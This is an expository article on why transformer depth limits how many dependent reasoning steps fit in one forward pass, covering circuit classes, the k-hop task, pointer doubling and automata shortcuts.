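# How transformer depth limits the number of inference steps in one forward pass

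## What counts as a step of inference inside one forward pass?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It predicts what comes next in a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes on the output of the layer before it. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. A model's designers choose the number of layers before training, and the trained model uses the same number for every prediction, easy or hard.

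Many problems consist of steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. With chain of thought, a model writes down its intermediate results and can read them back to continue. A model that has to answer immediately must complete all the dependent steps between its first layer and its last. How many it can fit depends in part on what counts as one step.

### From tokens to a prediction

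Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the computation in the form theorists use. An input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the text. A text of *n* tokens becomes *n* vectors, and every layer replaces these with *n* new ones.

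Each layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, moves information between positions. Every position *i* multiplies its vector by three learned matrices to get a query **q**ᵢ, a key **k**ᵢ and a value **v**ᵢ. It compares its query with the keys of the positions it may read, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp(s_{ij'})},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

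A further matrix then brings the sum back to length *d*. If one key fits the query much better than all the others, it gets nearly all the weight, and position *i* in effect looks up and copies a single value. A layer usually runs several of these lookups in parallel, in what are called attention heads. The sum stops at *j* = *i* because language models mask the future, so a position can read only itself and earlier positions.

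The second part is a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero (or applies a similar function) and multiplies by a second matrix. Each part adds its result to the existing vector. After the last layer, an output function turns the vector at the final position into the next token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again.

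### Why a late result cannot go back to an early layer

The computation at each position in layer ℓ uses the output of layer ℓ−1 at that position and earlier ones. It can't use what layer ℓ computes at other positions, or anything from higher layers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) draw the computation as a grid, with positions running rightward and layers upward, and point out that information travels at most *L* steps through it, where *L* is the number of layers. A longer text makes the grid wider without adding layers.

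Suppose that layer 40 of a 60-layer model works out that the person in question was born in Lisbon, but the knowledge of which river flows through Lisbon is stored in layer 15. Layers 41 to 60 can use the birthplace, at that position and at all later ones. Layer 15 can't, because it has already run at that position, and at later positions it reads only what layer 14 produced. It can use the birthplace only if the model emits the token "Lisbon", which then enters the next forward pass at the bottom. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a path of computation as running "up" or "right" through the grid, and "down" only through the chain of thought.

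### Serial and parallel work

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) uses Sudoku to explain the difference between serial and parallel work. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks follow directly from the printed numbers, so several people could fill them in at the same time. In a hard puzzle, each blank has to be filled in before the next can be worked out, so extra people don't help. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding people only speeds up the easy ones.

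Some work looks serial only because of how people usually do it. A cashier who adds up a thousand prices by keeping a running total makes 999 additions in a row. Five hundred cashiers could finish in ten rounds by adding the prices in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on. A problem may therefore need fewer dependent steps than the usual procedure for solving it. Liu and colleagues qualify their own argument in a related way, noting that a problem can be serial in general even when most of the cases that come up in practice have a shortcut.

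In one forward pass, a transformer can do far more work in parallel than in sequence. On a text of a million tokens, each attention head can make a million lookups at once, but each layer adds only one round of lookups.

### Depth, width, precision and length

The number of layers, *L*, is the model's depth. Width is the amount of information that a position can carry from one layer to the next. Kolaitis and Sengupta measure width by the product *H*·*d*·*p*, where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* is the length of the vectors, and *p* is the precision, or the number of bits in each number. Liu and colleagues complain that work on scaling usually reports one figure for a model's parameters and one for its computation, which treats depth and width as interchangeable.

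Current open models show that one model can have far more parameters than another but almost the same number of layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 61 layers for the Pro model and 43 for the smaller Flash. Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 60 layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about fifty times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B (1.6 trillion against 30.7 billion) but only one more layer. Moonshot's family is the deepest of the three. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 93 layers for 2.8 trillion parameters, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports the same number of layers for K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026.

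Some of these layers differ from the textbook kind. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 31B model with five local attention layers for every global one. The local layers see only a window of recent tokens, 1,024 according to the model card, so a position can fetch something directly from further back in only ten of the sixty layers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model in which three of every four layers are recurrent, meaning they keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token. The 69 "KDA" layers of Kimi K3 belong to the same family. Recurrent layers also move information sideways, from one token to the next within the same layer, so the picture of a strictly upward flow holds exactly only for the pure transformer, which is the subject of most of the theory.

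Precision also differs between theory and practice. Theorists commonly let *p* grow in proportion to log *n*, which is about the number of bits needed to write down a position in the text (20 bits for a million tokens). Google releases Gemma 4 in a 16-bit format and in compressed versions, the smallest of which stores weights in two or four bits and intermediate results in eight. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its weights in four bits. The gap matters less than it seems, because a model can spread one large number over several entries of a vector.

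Theorists let the length of the input, *n*, grow without bound while *L* stays constant. Kolaitis and Sengupta do not count *n* among the parameters of a transformer, because the same transformer can process short and long inputs. Practice has moved toward longer inputs at fixed depth. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of 4,000 tokens at first and a million at the end, with 61 layers throughout. For any single length, the number of possible inputs is finite, and a large enough table could hold all the answers. A claim that some task is out of reach is therefore interesting only when the inputs can grow and the model cannot grow freely with them. Such a result shows that a model of fixed depth must fail at some length, but it does not give the length at which a model with 61 layers fails.

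### A task in which the steps can be counted

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, defined a task that consists of dependent lookups and nothing else. They called it "*k*-hop induction heads", after a pattern of attention that earlier researchers had found in trained language models; *k*-hop task is the shorter name. The input is a string of letters. One hop goes from the current letter to its last earlier occurrence, and then to the letter that follows that occurrence. The *k*-hop task is to make *k* hops in a row, each from the place where the previous one landed, and to name the letter there. In symbols, for a string *X*,

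$$\mathrm{find}^1(i)=\max\{\,j\le i : X_{j-1}=X_i\,\},\qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i)=\mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\big),$$

and the answer at position *i* is the letter at position findᵏ(*i*), or a special blank symbol if the chain breaks off. Their example is the string "baebcabebdea":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
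| Letter | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

The hops start from the final *a*, at position 12. The last *a* before it is at position 6, and a *b* follows at position 7, so one hop gives *b*. The last *b* before position 7 is at position 4, and a *c* follows at position 5, so two hops give *c*. There is no *c* before position 5, so a third hop has no result.

The second hop depends on the position where the first hop ends. Knowing that the first hop ends on a *b* is not enough, because the string has four of them. A hop from the *b* at position 4 leads to *a*, from position 7 to *c*, from position 9 to *e*, and from position 1 nowhere. Everything needed for the task is in the string, so a wrong answer cannot come from a missing fact, as it can when someone asks a language model for the birthplace of a singer's mother.

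### One hop per layer?

A transformer with *L* layers can allow more or fewer than *L* hops in one forward pass, even though each hop is a lookup, attention performs lookups, and each layer applies attention once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 61 layers, but its limit is not necessarily 61 hops.

For short chains, it overestimates how many hops a given number of layers can perform. The construction that Sanford and colleagues give for the *k*-hop task uses two layers for a single hop. In the example, the vector at position 7 starts with the letter *b* and the number 7, and nothing in it marks this *b* as the letter after an *a*. The final *a* could attend to the earlier *a* at position 6, but the vector there has no information about the letter to its right. So the first layer copies into each position the letter on its left. In the second layer, the final *a* can attend to the most recent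 position with an *a* on its left, which holds the *b*.

Steps that involve more than a lookup may take even more layers. Sanford and colleagues let each position compute any function of its own vector within one layer and restrict only the exchange between positions. This makes their impossibility results stronger, but a real MLP is far more limited, so a step such as multiplying two long numbers could well take several real layers.

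A layer also contains many basic operations that must run one after another. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) counts these operations in Gemma 3 1B, a small model of Google's previous generation, and finds at most 73 in sequence for one block with local attention. It gives an upper bound because the exact minimum is computationally hard to find. For attention over the whole text, the count grows with the logarithm of the text's length, because adding numbers in parallel pairs takes one more round each time the quantity of numbers doubles. Most of these operations are intermediate steps in computing sums and products, so 73 of them in sequence do not amount to 73 inferences. The layer is still the more useful unit, because it is one round in which every position can read from the others.

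For long chains, the guess underestimates how many hops a transformer can make. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough for *k* hops, with one attention head per layer and vectors whose length does not grow with the input. By this formula, sixteen hops take six layers, and a million would take 21, about a third of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro has. The method is pointer doubling, in which all positions simultaneously combine jumps already computed into jumps twice as long. The theorem is about a transformer whose weights are chosen for the task, and training may or may not produce such weights. Sanford and colleagues do note an earlier experimental hint that trained transformers can exceed one step per layer. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues observed them performing more sequential operations than they had layers on a synthetic task called LEGO.

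## Which problems are out of reach for any transformer of fixed depth?

The construction that handles a million hops with 21 layers needs more layers for longer chains, though the number grows slowly. This does not rule out a cleverer construction that handles every length with the same number of layers. Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, an older and simpler model of parallel computation. They have shown how to rebuild any transformer of fixed depth as a circuit of fixed depth, so no such transformer can compute in a single forward pass what these circuits cannot.

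### Circuits and their classes

A circuit consists of gates joined by wires that never form a loop. The input is a string of bits, each gate computes one bit from the bits on its incoming wires, and the last gate outputs the answer, yes or no. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer. Gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to time and size to the amount of hardware.

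A circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. In all the circuit classes below, the number of gates can grow polynomially with *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³. The classes differ in depth and in the kinds of gates they allow.

Theorists also require a family of circuits to be uniform, meaning that one simple procedure can produce the circuit for any given input length. Without this condition, a family could solve problems that no algorithm can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. If all possible computer programs are numbered, a string of *N* ones can stand for the question of whether program *N* ever stops. No algorithm can answer this for every *N*, but a family of circuits can, because each length has only one answer, which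 can be built into the circuit for that length.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to an AND or OR | Does the text contain an *a* directly followed by a *b*? |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Does the text contain more *b*'s than *a*'s? |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log *n*; gates with at most two inputs | Is (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) true? |
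| L | A step-by-step program with a working memory of about log *n* bits | Does a network of two-way streets connect A and B? |
| NL | The same memory, but the program may guess, and a "yes" needs only one lucky series of guesses | Does a route lead from A to B through one-way streets? |
| P | A step-by-step program that runs for polynomial time | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

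Each class contains the ones above it. In the AC0 example, a separate gate checks each pair of neighbouring positions and a single OR gate collects the results, so the depth is the same for ten letters as for ten million. TC0 lies inside NC1 because two-input gates can count votes in pairs, much as the cashiers added prices. A small circuit of logarithmic depth can therefore replace each majority gate, and a constant number of these circuits in a row still has logarithmic depth.

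TC0 is more powerful than its definition suggests. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, lists the arithmetic that fits into it, which includes adding *n* long numbers, multiplying *n* long numbers and dividing one long number by another. (DLOGTIME is a strict form of uniformity.)

### From transformer to circuit, step by step

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the central theorem, that everything a transformer computes in one forward pass lies in TC0 if its layers and weights are the same for all inputs and it uses O(log *n*) bits for each number. Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and O(log *n*) means at most some constant times log *n*. The proof translates the transformer into a sentence of first-order logic with an added quantifier, "for at least half of all positions". Earlier work had established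 that this logic describes exactly the problems in uniform TC0.

We can also understand the same result directly in terms of circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how to build a small circuit for each operation inside a layer, then connect these circuits in order. Two building blocks are enough for this construction.

The simpler one is a table. Suppose that the vectors have a fixed length. A vector then holds at most *c*·log₂ *n* bits for some constant *c*, and can take at most

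$$2^{c\log_2 n}=n^c$$

different values. A circuit can provide one AND gate to recognise each of them. For each bit of the result, an OR gate then collects the values for which this bit should be 1. The circuit has constant depth and polynomial size, and it works for any function of one vector or of a few vectors, however complicated the function is.

A table cannot add up *n* numbers, because they have too many possible combinations of values, so the circuit uses majority gates instead. With some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether at least *T* of its other inputs are on. If every bit worth one is connected to the gate once, every bit worth two twice, every bit worth four four times, and so on, the gate tests whether the sum is at least *T*. When each number has O(log *n*) bits, the sum is at most polynomial in *n*, so the circuit has room for one gate for every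 possible *T*, all in parallel.

Adding 5, 3 and 6 in this way uses 21 gates, with thresholds from 1 to 21, because 21 is the largest possible sum of three three-bit numbers. The gates with thresholds from 1 to 14 switch on and the rest stay off, so the highest threshold among the gates that are on is the sum, 14. No digit carries over from one column to the next, and adding a million numbers takes no more levels than adding three.

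One layer of the transformer then takes these steps:

1. A table at each position turns the vector into a query, a key and a value.
2. For every pair of positions, a table computes the attention score from one query and one key. All of these roughly *n*² tables work at once.
3. A table replaces each score by its exponential.
4. For each position, the adding circuit sums the exponentials. This is the softmax sum, the denominator in the attention formula.
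5. A table divides each exponential by that sum, which gives the attention weights.
6. A table multiplies each value by its weight, and the adding circuit sums the products. The result is the weighted average.
7. A table does the work of the MLP and adds the result to the existing vector.

Each step in a layer takes a constant number of levels, so the whole layer does too. If a layer took 20 levels, a model with 61 layers would become a circuit with 1,220 levels whether the text had a thousand tokens or a million, and only the number of gates would grow with the length of the text.

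This version assumes numbers with a fixed decimal point. Real models use floating-point numbers, which are harder to add because they can differ enormously in size. Chiang's method sorts the numbers into groups of similar size and adds up each group exactly. It then uses only the largest group total and, to round correctly, the sign of the next largest.

The theorem applies to a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the proof fails once the model can add its own tokens to the input, because each new token adds another pass, and so another 1,220 levels in the example. They also conclude that one forward pass of any such transformer can be reduced to a single integer division, because integer division is among the hardest problems in TC0. Simple rules turn the input into two large numbers, and the transformer's yes-or-no answer is one particular bit of their quotient.

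By the theorem, no transformer of fixed depth can solve a problem outside TC0, but some problems inside TC0 may also be out of reach. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences in their logic have no matching transformer.

### The role of precision

The proof lets the number of bits grow with the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the class shrinks to AC0 if the number of bits is constant. This is largely because of the attention weights. With a fixed number of bits *p*, the model can't represent positive numbers below a certain size. The weights of one attention head add up to one, so only a limited number of them can be above zero, at most 2 to the power 2ᵖ by Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a longer text, every weight is rounded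 to zero, so the model cannot take a majority vote over a text of arbitrary length.

Chiang proved that a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC0 even if the number of bits per number grows like a polynomial in *n*, which could mean a million bits for a text of a thousand tokens. Tables would be far too large at this precision, so his proof uses the known TC0 circuits for arithmetic and computes exponentials with a truncated series. Theorists had proved the earlier limits for rounded versions of the transformer, so the exact version, with real numbers, might still have been able to solve problems outside TC0. Chiang's result implies that it can do so only if its decisions depend on differences smaller than 2 to the power −*n*ᵏ for every fixed *k*.

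Results were also hard to compare because researchers had made different assumptions about attention, width and uniformity. Svete and colleagues worked out which of these choices matter. They studied transformers that receive extra blank tokens (padding), because these match circuit classes exactly instead of only falling within them. At constant depth, such transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 if precision is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if precision grows at least like log *n*. These results hold whether attention uses the softmax or picks out only the best-scoring positions, and whether the vectors have constant or growing length, provided each position has enough bits in total to store its own number. Apart from precision, only depth changes the class. If the number of layers grows with log *n*, the transformers match classes of deeper circuits.

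### Problems that need more than constant depth, if TC0 differs from NC1

Theorists look for problems outside TC0 among the hardest problems in the larger classes. A problem is complete for NC1 if it belongs to NC1 and a very simple, constant-depth translation can turn any other problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could solve one NC1-complete problem, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

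Evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1. The formula in the table, (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), consists only of constants and connectives. The first bracketed part is 0 and the second is 1, so the formula is true. Chiang contrasts this with checking whether the brackets in a formula match, which a fixed-depth transformer can do by counting to confirm that no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and that the totals are equal. Counting does not give the formula's value, which depends on how the parts are nested.

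Another complete problem is to multiply a sequence of permutations, that is, to carry out a series of rearrangements one after another. Take five cups A to E in a row and two ways of moving them. Move *a* sends the cup in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 back to place 1. Move *b* does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. The sequence *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* gives:

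| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| *a* | C A B D E |
| *b* | C A E B D |
| *a* | E C A B D |
| *b* | E C D A B |

The order of the moves matters. Applying *a* and then *b* gives CAEBD, but applying *b* and then *a* gives EABCD. Sequences of *a* and *b* can produce all 60 rearrangements that are possible with an even number of swaps. These rearrangements form a group called A5. The word problem for A5 is to find the overall result of a sequence of *n* such rearrangements.

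A person with five cups can solve this in one pass, remembering only the current order. The work can also run in parallel, because the moves can be grouped in any way. In the example, the pair *a*, *b* combines into a single move that turns ABCDE into CAEBD. Applying that move twice gives ECDAB, the same result as before. Repeatedly combining pairs this way reduces a sequence of *n* moves to a single move in about log₂ *n* rounds, so the word problem is in NC1. It is an open question whether a constant number of rounds would be enough.

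Fixed depth would be enough for some other sets of moves. If every move shifts the whole row one place left or right, with the end cup moving round to the other side, the result depends only on the number of moves of each kind, which majority gates can count. Tracking any rearrangements of three or four objects also reduces to a few stages of counting, even though the order of moves matters. A5 is the smallest group with no such reduction.

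David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem for A5 is complete for NC1, because sequences of moves can act as logical gates. Suppose *a* and its reversal take place only if a statement *P* is true, and *b* and its reversal only if a statement *Q* is true. The sequence is *a*, *b*, undo *a*, undo *b*. If both statements are true, it changes ABCDE to AEBDC. If only *P* is true, *a* and its reversal cancel out and nothing changes; the same happens with *b* if only *Q* is true. The cups therefore move exactly when *P* AND *Q* is true. This change again rotates three cups, B, C and E, so it can serve as *a* or *b* in a longer sequence. Each level of nesting makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit of depth *c*·log₂ *n* becomes a sequence of about *n*²ᶜ moves, which is still polynomial.

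Li and colleagues use the larger group S5, which contains all 120 rearrangements of five objects. They note that composing these rearrangements is provably outside AC0 and widely conjectured to be outside TC0. Working out where five people end up sitting after a series of seat swaps is the same problem.

Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path connects two given nodes, is complete for L in undirected graphs and for NL in directed graphs. Both classes contain NC1, so connectivity is at least as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer of fixed depth therefore cannot solve it for graphs of every size.

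A few problems can be proved out of reach without relying on any unproved assumption. One example, mentioned by Merrill and Sabharwal, is the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. If rows stand for workers, columns for jobs, and a 1 means that the worker can do the job, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Uniform TC0 circuits provably cannot compute it, so no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can. This is unsurprising, since no polynomial-time algorithm for the permanent is known. The word problem is more interesting because it is easy for a step-by-step program and becomes hard only when the number of rounds has to stay constant.

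### What remains unproved

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. Theorists know that AC0 is smaller than TC0, because circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot take a majority vote with only AND, OR and NOT gates, but they have no such proof for the larger classes in the table. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. If the two were equal, circuits of constant depth could solve every problem that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time. The theorem about transformers would still be true, but it would rule out hardly anything of practical interest.

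Known lower bounds for threshold circuits show only that circuits of a given constant depth need slightly more than *n* wires for certain problems, whereas a separation requires a bound larger than every polynomial. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that the methods that had given such bounds for AC0 belong to a type, called "natural proofs", that cannot give one for TC0 if common cryptographic assumptions hold.

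AI systems proved several major results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but none of them settles which problems are out of reach for a transformer of fixed depth. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that polynomial-size circuits that add and multiply variables cannot compute the permanent. Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs end in a diagonalization, an old technique that should avoid the natural-proofs obstacle. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than circuits that work on individual bits, so a limit on the first kind does not carry over to the second.

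A paper that OpenAI released on 24 November contains a new limit for ordinary circuits. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), it implies that a circuit of two-input gates needs slightly more than linear size to check a list for repeated entries. This bound is far smaller than one that exceeds every polynomial. The problem could not separate TC0 from NC1 anyway, because a constant-depth circuit can solve it by comparing all pairs of entries at once.

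Fortnow considered P versus NP, the best-known question in complexity theory, "far out of reach for man or machine", but one day later Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1, since both lie inside P, though its method might help.

In the same months, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, is 9/4. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, and the long failure to find constant-depth circuits for problems like the A5 word problem supports them, but the separation is unproven and this consensus could also be wrong.

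In October, AI systems refuted another widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for *n* yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps for some constant *c* > 0. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, OpenAI found an algorithm that needs only about

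$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, which is still far more than any polynomial.

The results about transformers do not depend on this hypothesis. The simulation in TC0 is a construction that needs no assumption about hard problems. The claim that the A5 word problem is out of reach requires only that TC0 differs from NC1. That assumption concerns how many rounds a problem needs, while the hypothesis concerns the total number of steps. The word problem takes very few total steps, since it can be solved in a single pass over the input, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not affect the claim.

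### Does the theorem limit a model whose inputs are bounded?

Every real model has a maximum input length, and a circuit of constant depth can contain a table of all the answers for inputs up to a fixed length. One could therefore object that a theorem about growing input length *n* rules out nothing for a particular model.

The objection to the AC0 result for constant precision is largely right. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that a head that computes in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can spread its attention evenly over more than 10⁴⁰ tokens, and one that uses the standard 16-bit format over about 10⁸. No text is long enough to reach the first limit, and current context windows are below the second. For an 8-bit format, though, the estimate is only 2,048 tokens, so a model that stored its attention weights in eight bits would exceed the limit on ordinary documents. Merrill and Sabharwal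 let precision grow with log *n* because this describes real models better than a constant does.

The argument about tables is weaker against the TC0 result, because the tables become too large almost immediately. There are 60⁷, or about 2.8 trillion, sequences of seven moves from A5, which is already more than the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For twenty moves, there are about 4 × 10³⁵. A model that handles long sequences must therefore combine moves somehow, and the number of rounds then matters.

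But the number of rounds needed to combine moves in pairs grows only logarithmically, so twenty rounds are enough for a million moves. If each round took two layers, a model would need about 40, fewer than the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If TC0 differs from NC1, the theorem shows that no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length, but it does not show that a model with 61 layers must fail at the A5 word problem on any input that fits into its context window.

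Shortcuts are much less likely for problems that are complete for P, such as evaluating a given circuit. A description of a circuit with a thousand levels fits easily into a million tokens, and the obvious method evaluates one level per round, which takes a thousand rounds. Nobody knows a general method that needs only a few dozen, and most theorists believe that no method with logarithmically many rounds exists. Without a shortcut, a model with 61 layers would have to evaluate more than 16 levels per layer on average. If each gate has two inputs, the value of one gate can depend on 2¹⁶ = 65,536 gates sixteen levels below it.

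The difference also appears in experiments on inputs of limited length. Li and colleagues trained transformers to answer without intermediate steps. One layer was enough to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a problem in TC0. For composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, the models needed many layers or failed. The tasks they struggled with were the ones that theorists conjecture to be serial, though a failure in training does not prove that no suitable weights exist.

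The theorem does not specify the size of the polynomial or any of the constants. A limit stated in actual numbers of layers and tokens must also account for the model's width.

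## How can a few layers follow a very long chain of pointers?

If a thousand people stand in a row, each holding a card with the number of another place in the row, one person can find where a chain of eight cards leads by walking from place to place and reading them one by one. If everyone takes part, three rounds are enough. In each round, everyone looks up the card at the place written on their own card, then replaces their own number with the one they found. After one round, every card gives the place two steps further on, after two rounds four, and after three rounds eight.

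This method is called pointer doubling. It takes far more work than following the chain one pointer at a time, because a thousand people look something up in every round even if only one chain matters. A transformer does that much work anyway, since each layer runs at every position of the text.

### Eight hops in five layers

Sanford and colleagues apply the method to the *k*-hop task, in which each hop leads from a letter to its last earlier occurrence and on to the letter after that. Their transformer for *k* hops has ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers with one attention head each:

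| Hops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The string "highfgefdecdbcaba" contains a chain of eight hops. It starts from the final *a*, at position 17, and runs through positions 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 to the *i* at position 2. The first two layers find where one hop leads, and each later layer doubles the length of the jumps. For each layer, the table shows where the jump from each position on the chain lands, with a dash where the chain has run out.

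| Position | Letter | Layer 2: one hop | Layer 3: two hops | Layer 4: four hops | Layer 5: eight hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | a | 16 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| 16 | b | 14 | 12 | 8 | – |
| 14 | c | 12 | 10 | 6 | – |
| 12 | d | 10 | 8 | 4 | – |
| 10 | e | 8 | 6 | 2 | – |
| 8 | f | 6 | 4 | – | – |
| 6 | g | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| 4 | h | 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | i | – | – | – | – |

In layer 3, position 17 attends to position 16 and copies the number 14 from it. In layer 4, it attends to position 14, which by then holds the number 10. In layer 5, it attends to position 10, which holds the number 2 and the letter *i*. Position 17 has made only three lookups since its first hop, but it depends on lookups made at other positions. Position 10 holds the number 2 only because, in layer 4, it combined its own two-hop jump with that of position 6.

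These lookups require a head that can attend to a position by its number. One simple way is to give position *j* the key (*j*, *j*²) and to use the query (2*t*, −1) when the target is position *t*. The score is then

$$2tj-j^2=t^2-(t-j)^2,$$

which is highest at *j* = *t*. For *t* = 16, position 16 scores 256 and its neighbours 255. Multiplying all scores by a large enough factor gives position 16 nearly all the weight.

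The vectors can stay short because each position stores only one destination and the letter found there, whether the jump covers one hop or a thousand. Masking later positions doesn't cause a problem because every hop in this task leads backward.

### When the number of hops is not a power of two

For other values of *k*, the construction combines jumps of different lengths according to the binary digits of *k*. Six is 110 in binary, for example, so it combines a jump of 4 with a jump of 2. Besides its doubling jump, each position stores a second destination, initially itself. If the digit for a jump length is 1, the position replaces its second destination with the one stored at the far end of that jump, and otherwise it leaves it unchanged.

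For six hops, the digit for one hop is 0, so layer 3 leaves the second destination unchanged. In layer 4, each position copies the second destination stored two hops ahead, so position 17 now stores 14 and position 10 stores 6. In layer 5, position 17 copies the 6 from position 10, which is four hops ahead. The answer is *g*, the sixth letter of the chain after the starting *a*. A single lookup per layer fetches both the longer jump and the second destination, so one head is still enough.

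Six hops thus take five layers, although the theorem's formula gives four. Four layers can't be enough for this construction, because no jump is longer than four hops after layer 4. The error is in the published proof, where the step for a digit 1 adds a jump half as long as it should. Followed literally, the proof's construction for six hops makes only three. With the correct lengths, the logarithm has to be rounded up, and *k* hops take ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ + 2 layers, so a million hops take 22 layers instead of 21. The two formulas agree for powers of two, and the depth grows with log *k* in both. When Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on the task, each extra layer also roughly doubled the number of hops the models could make.

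### Combining moves before the starting point is known

A similar method works for any finite automaton, which is a process with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads. The five cups are an example, with one state for each order of the cups. In other automata, the same symbol can take several states to the same next state, so no later symbol can undo that step.

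Take a robot in a corridor with four cells. R moves it one cell to the right and L one cell to the left, and at a wall it stays where it is. Nobody can say where the second half of a long list of moves will take the robot without knowing where the first half ends. It is possible, however, to work out the result for all four cells in advance:

| Moves | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 |
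|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R, R | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| L, R | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| R, R, L, R | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row combines the two rows above it. From cell 1, the moves R, R lead to cell 3, and from there the moves L, R lead back to cell 3. The combined row has four entries, like the rows it came from, and a row for a million moves would also have four.

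Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that this works for every finite automaton. For *T* steps, the transformer needs a number of layers proportional to log *T*. The length of its vectors grows in proportion to the number of states, and the width of its MLPs in proportion to the square of that number. Limits on width are needed to exclude trivial solutions, such as handling 10,000 steps in 100 layers by looking up 100 steps at a time in a table. With two possible symbols, that table would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

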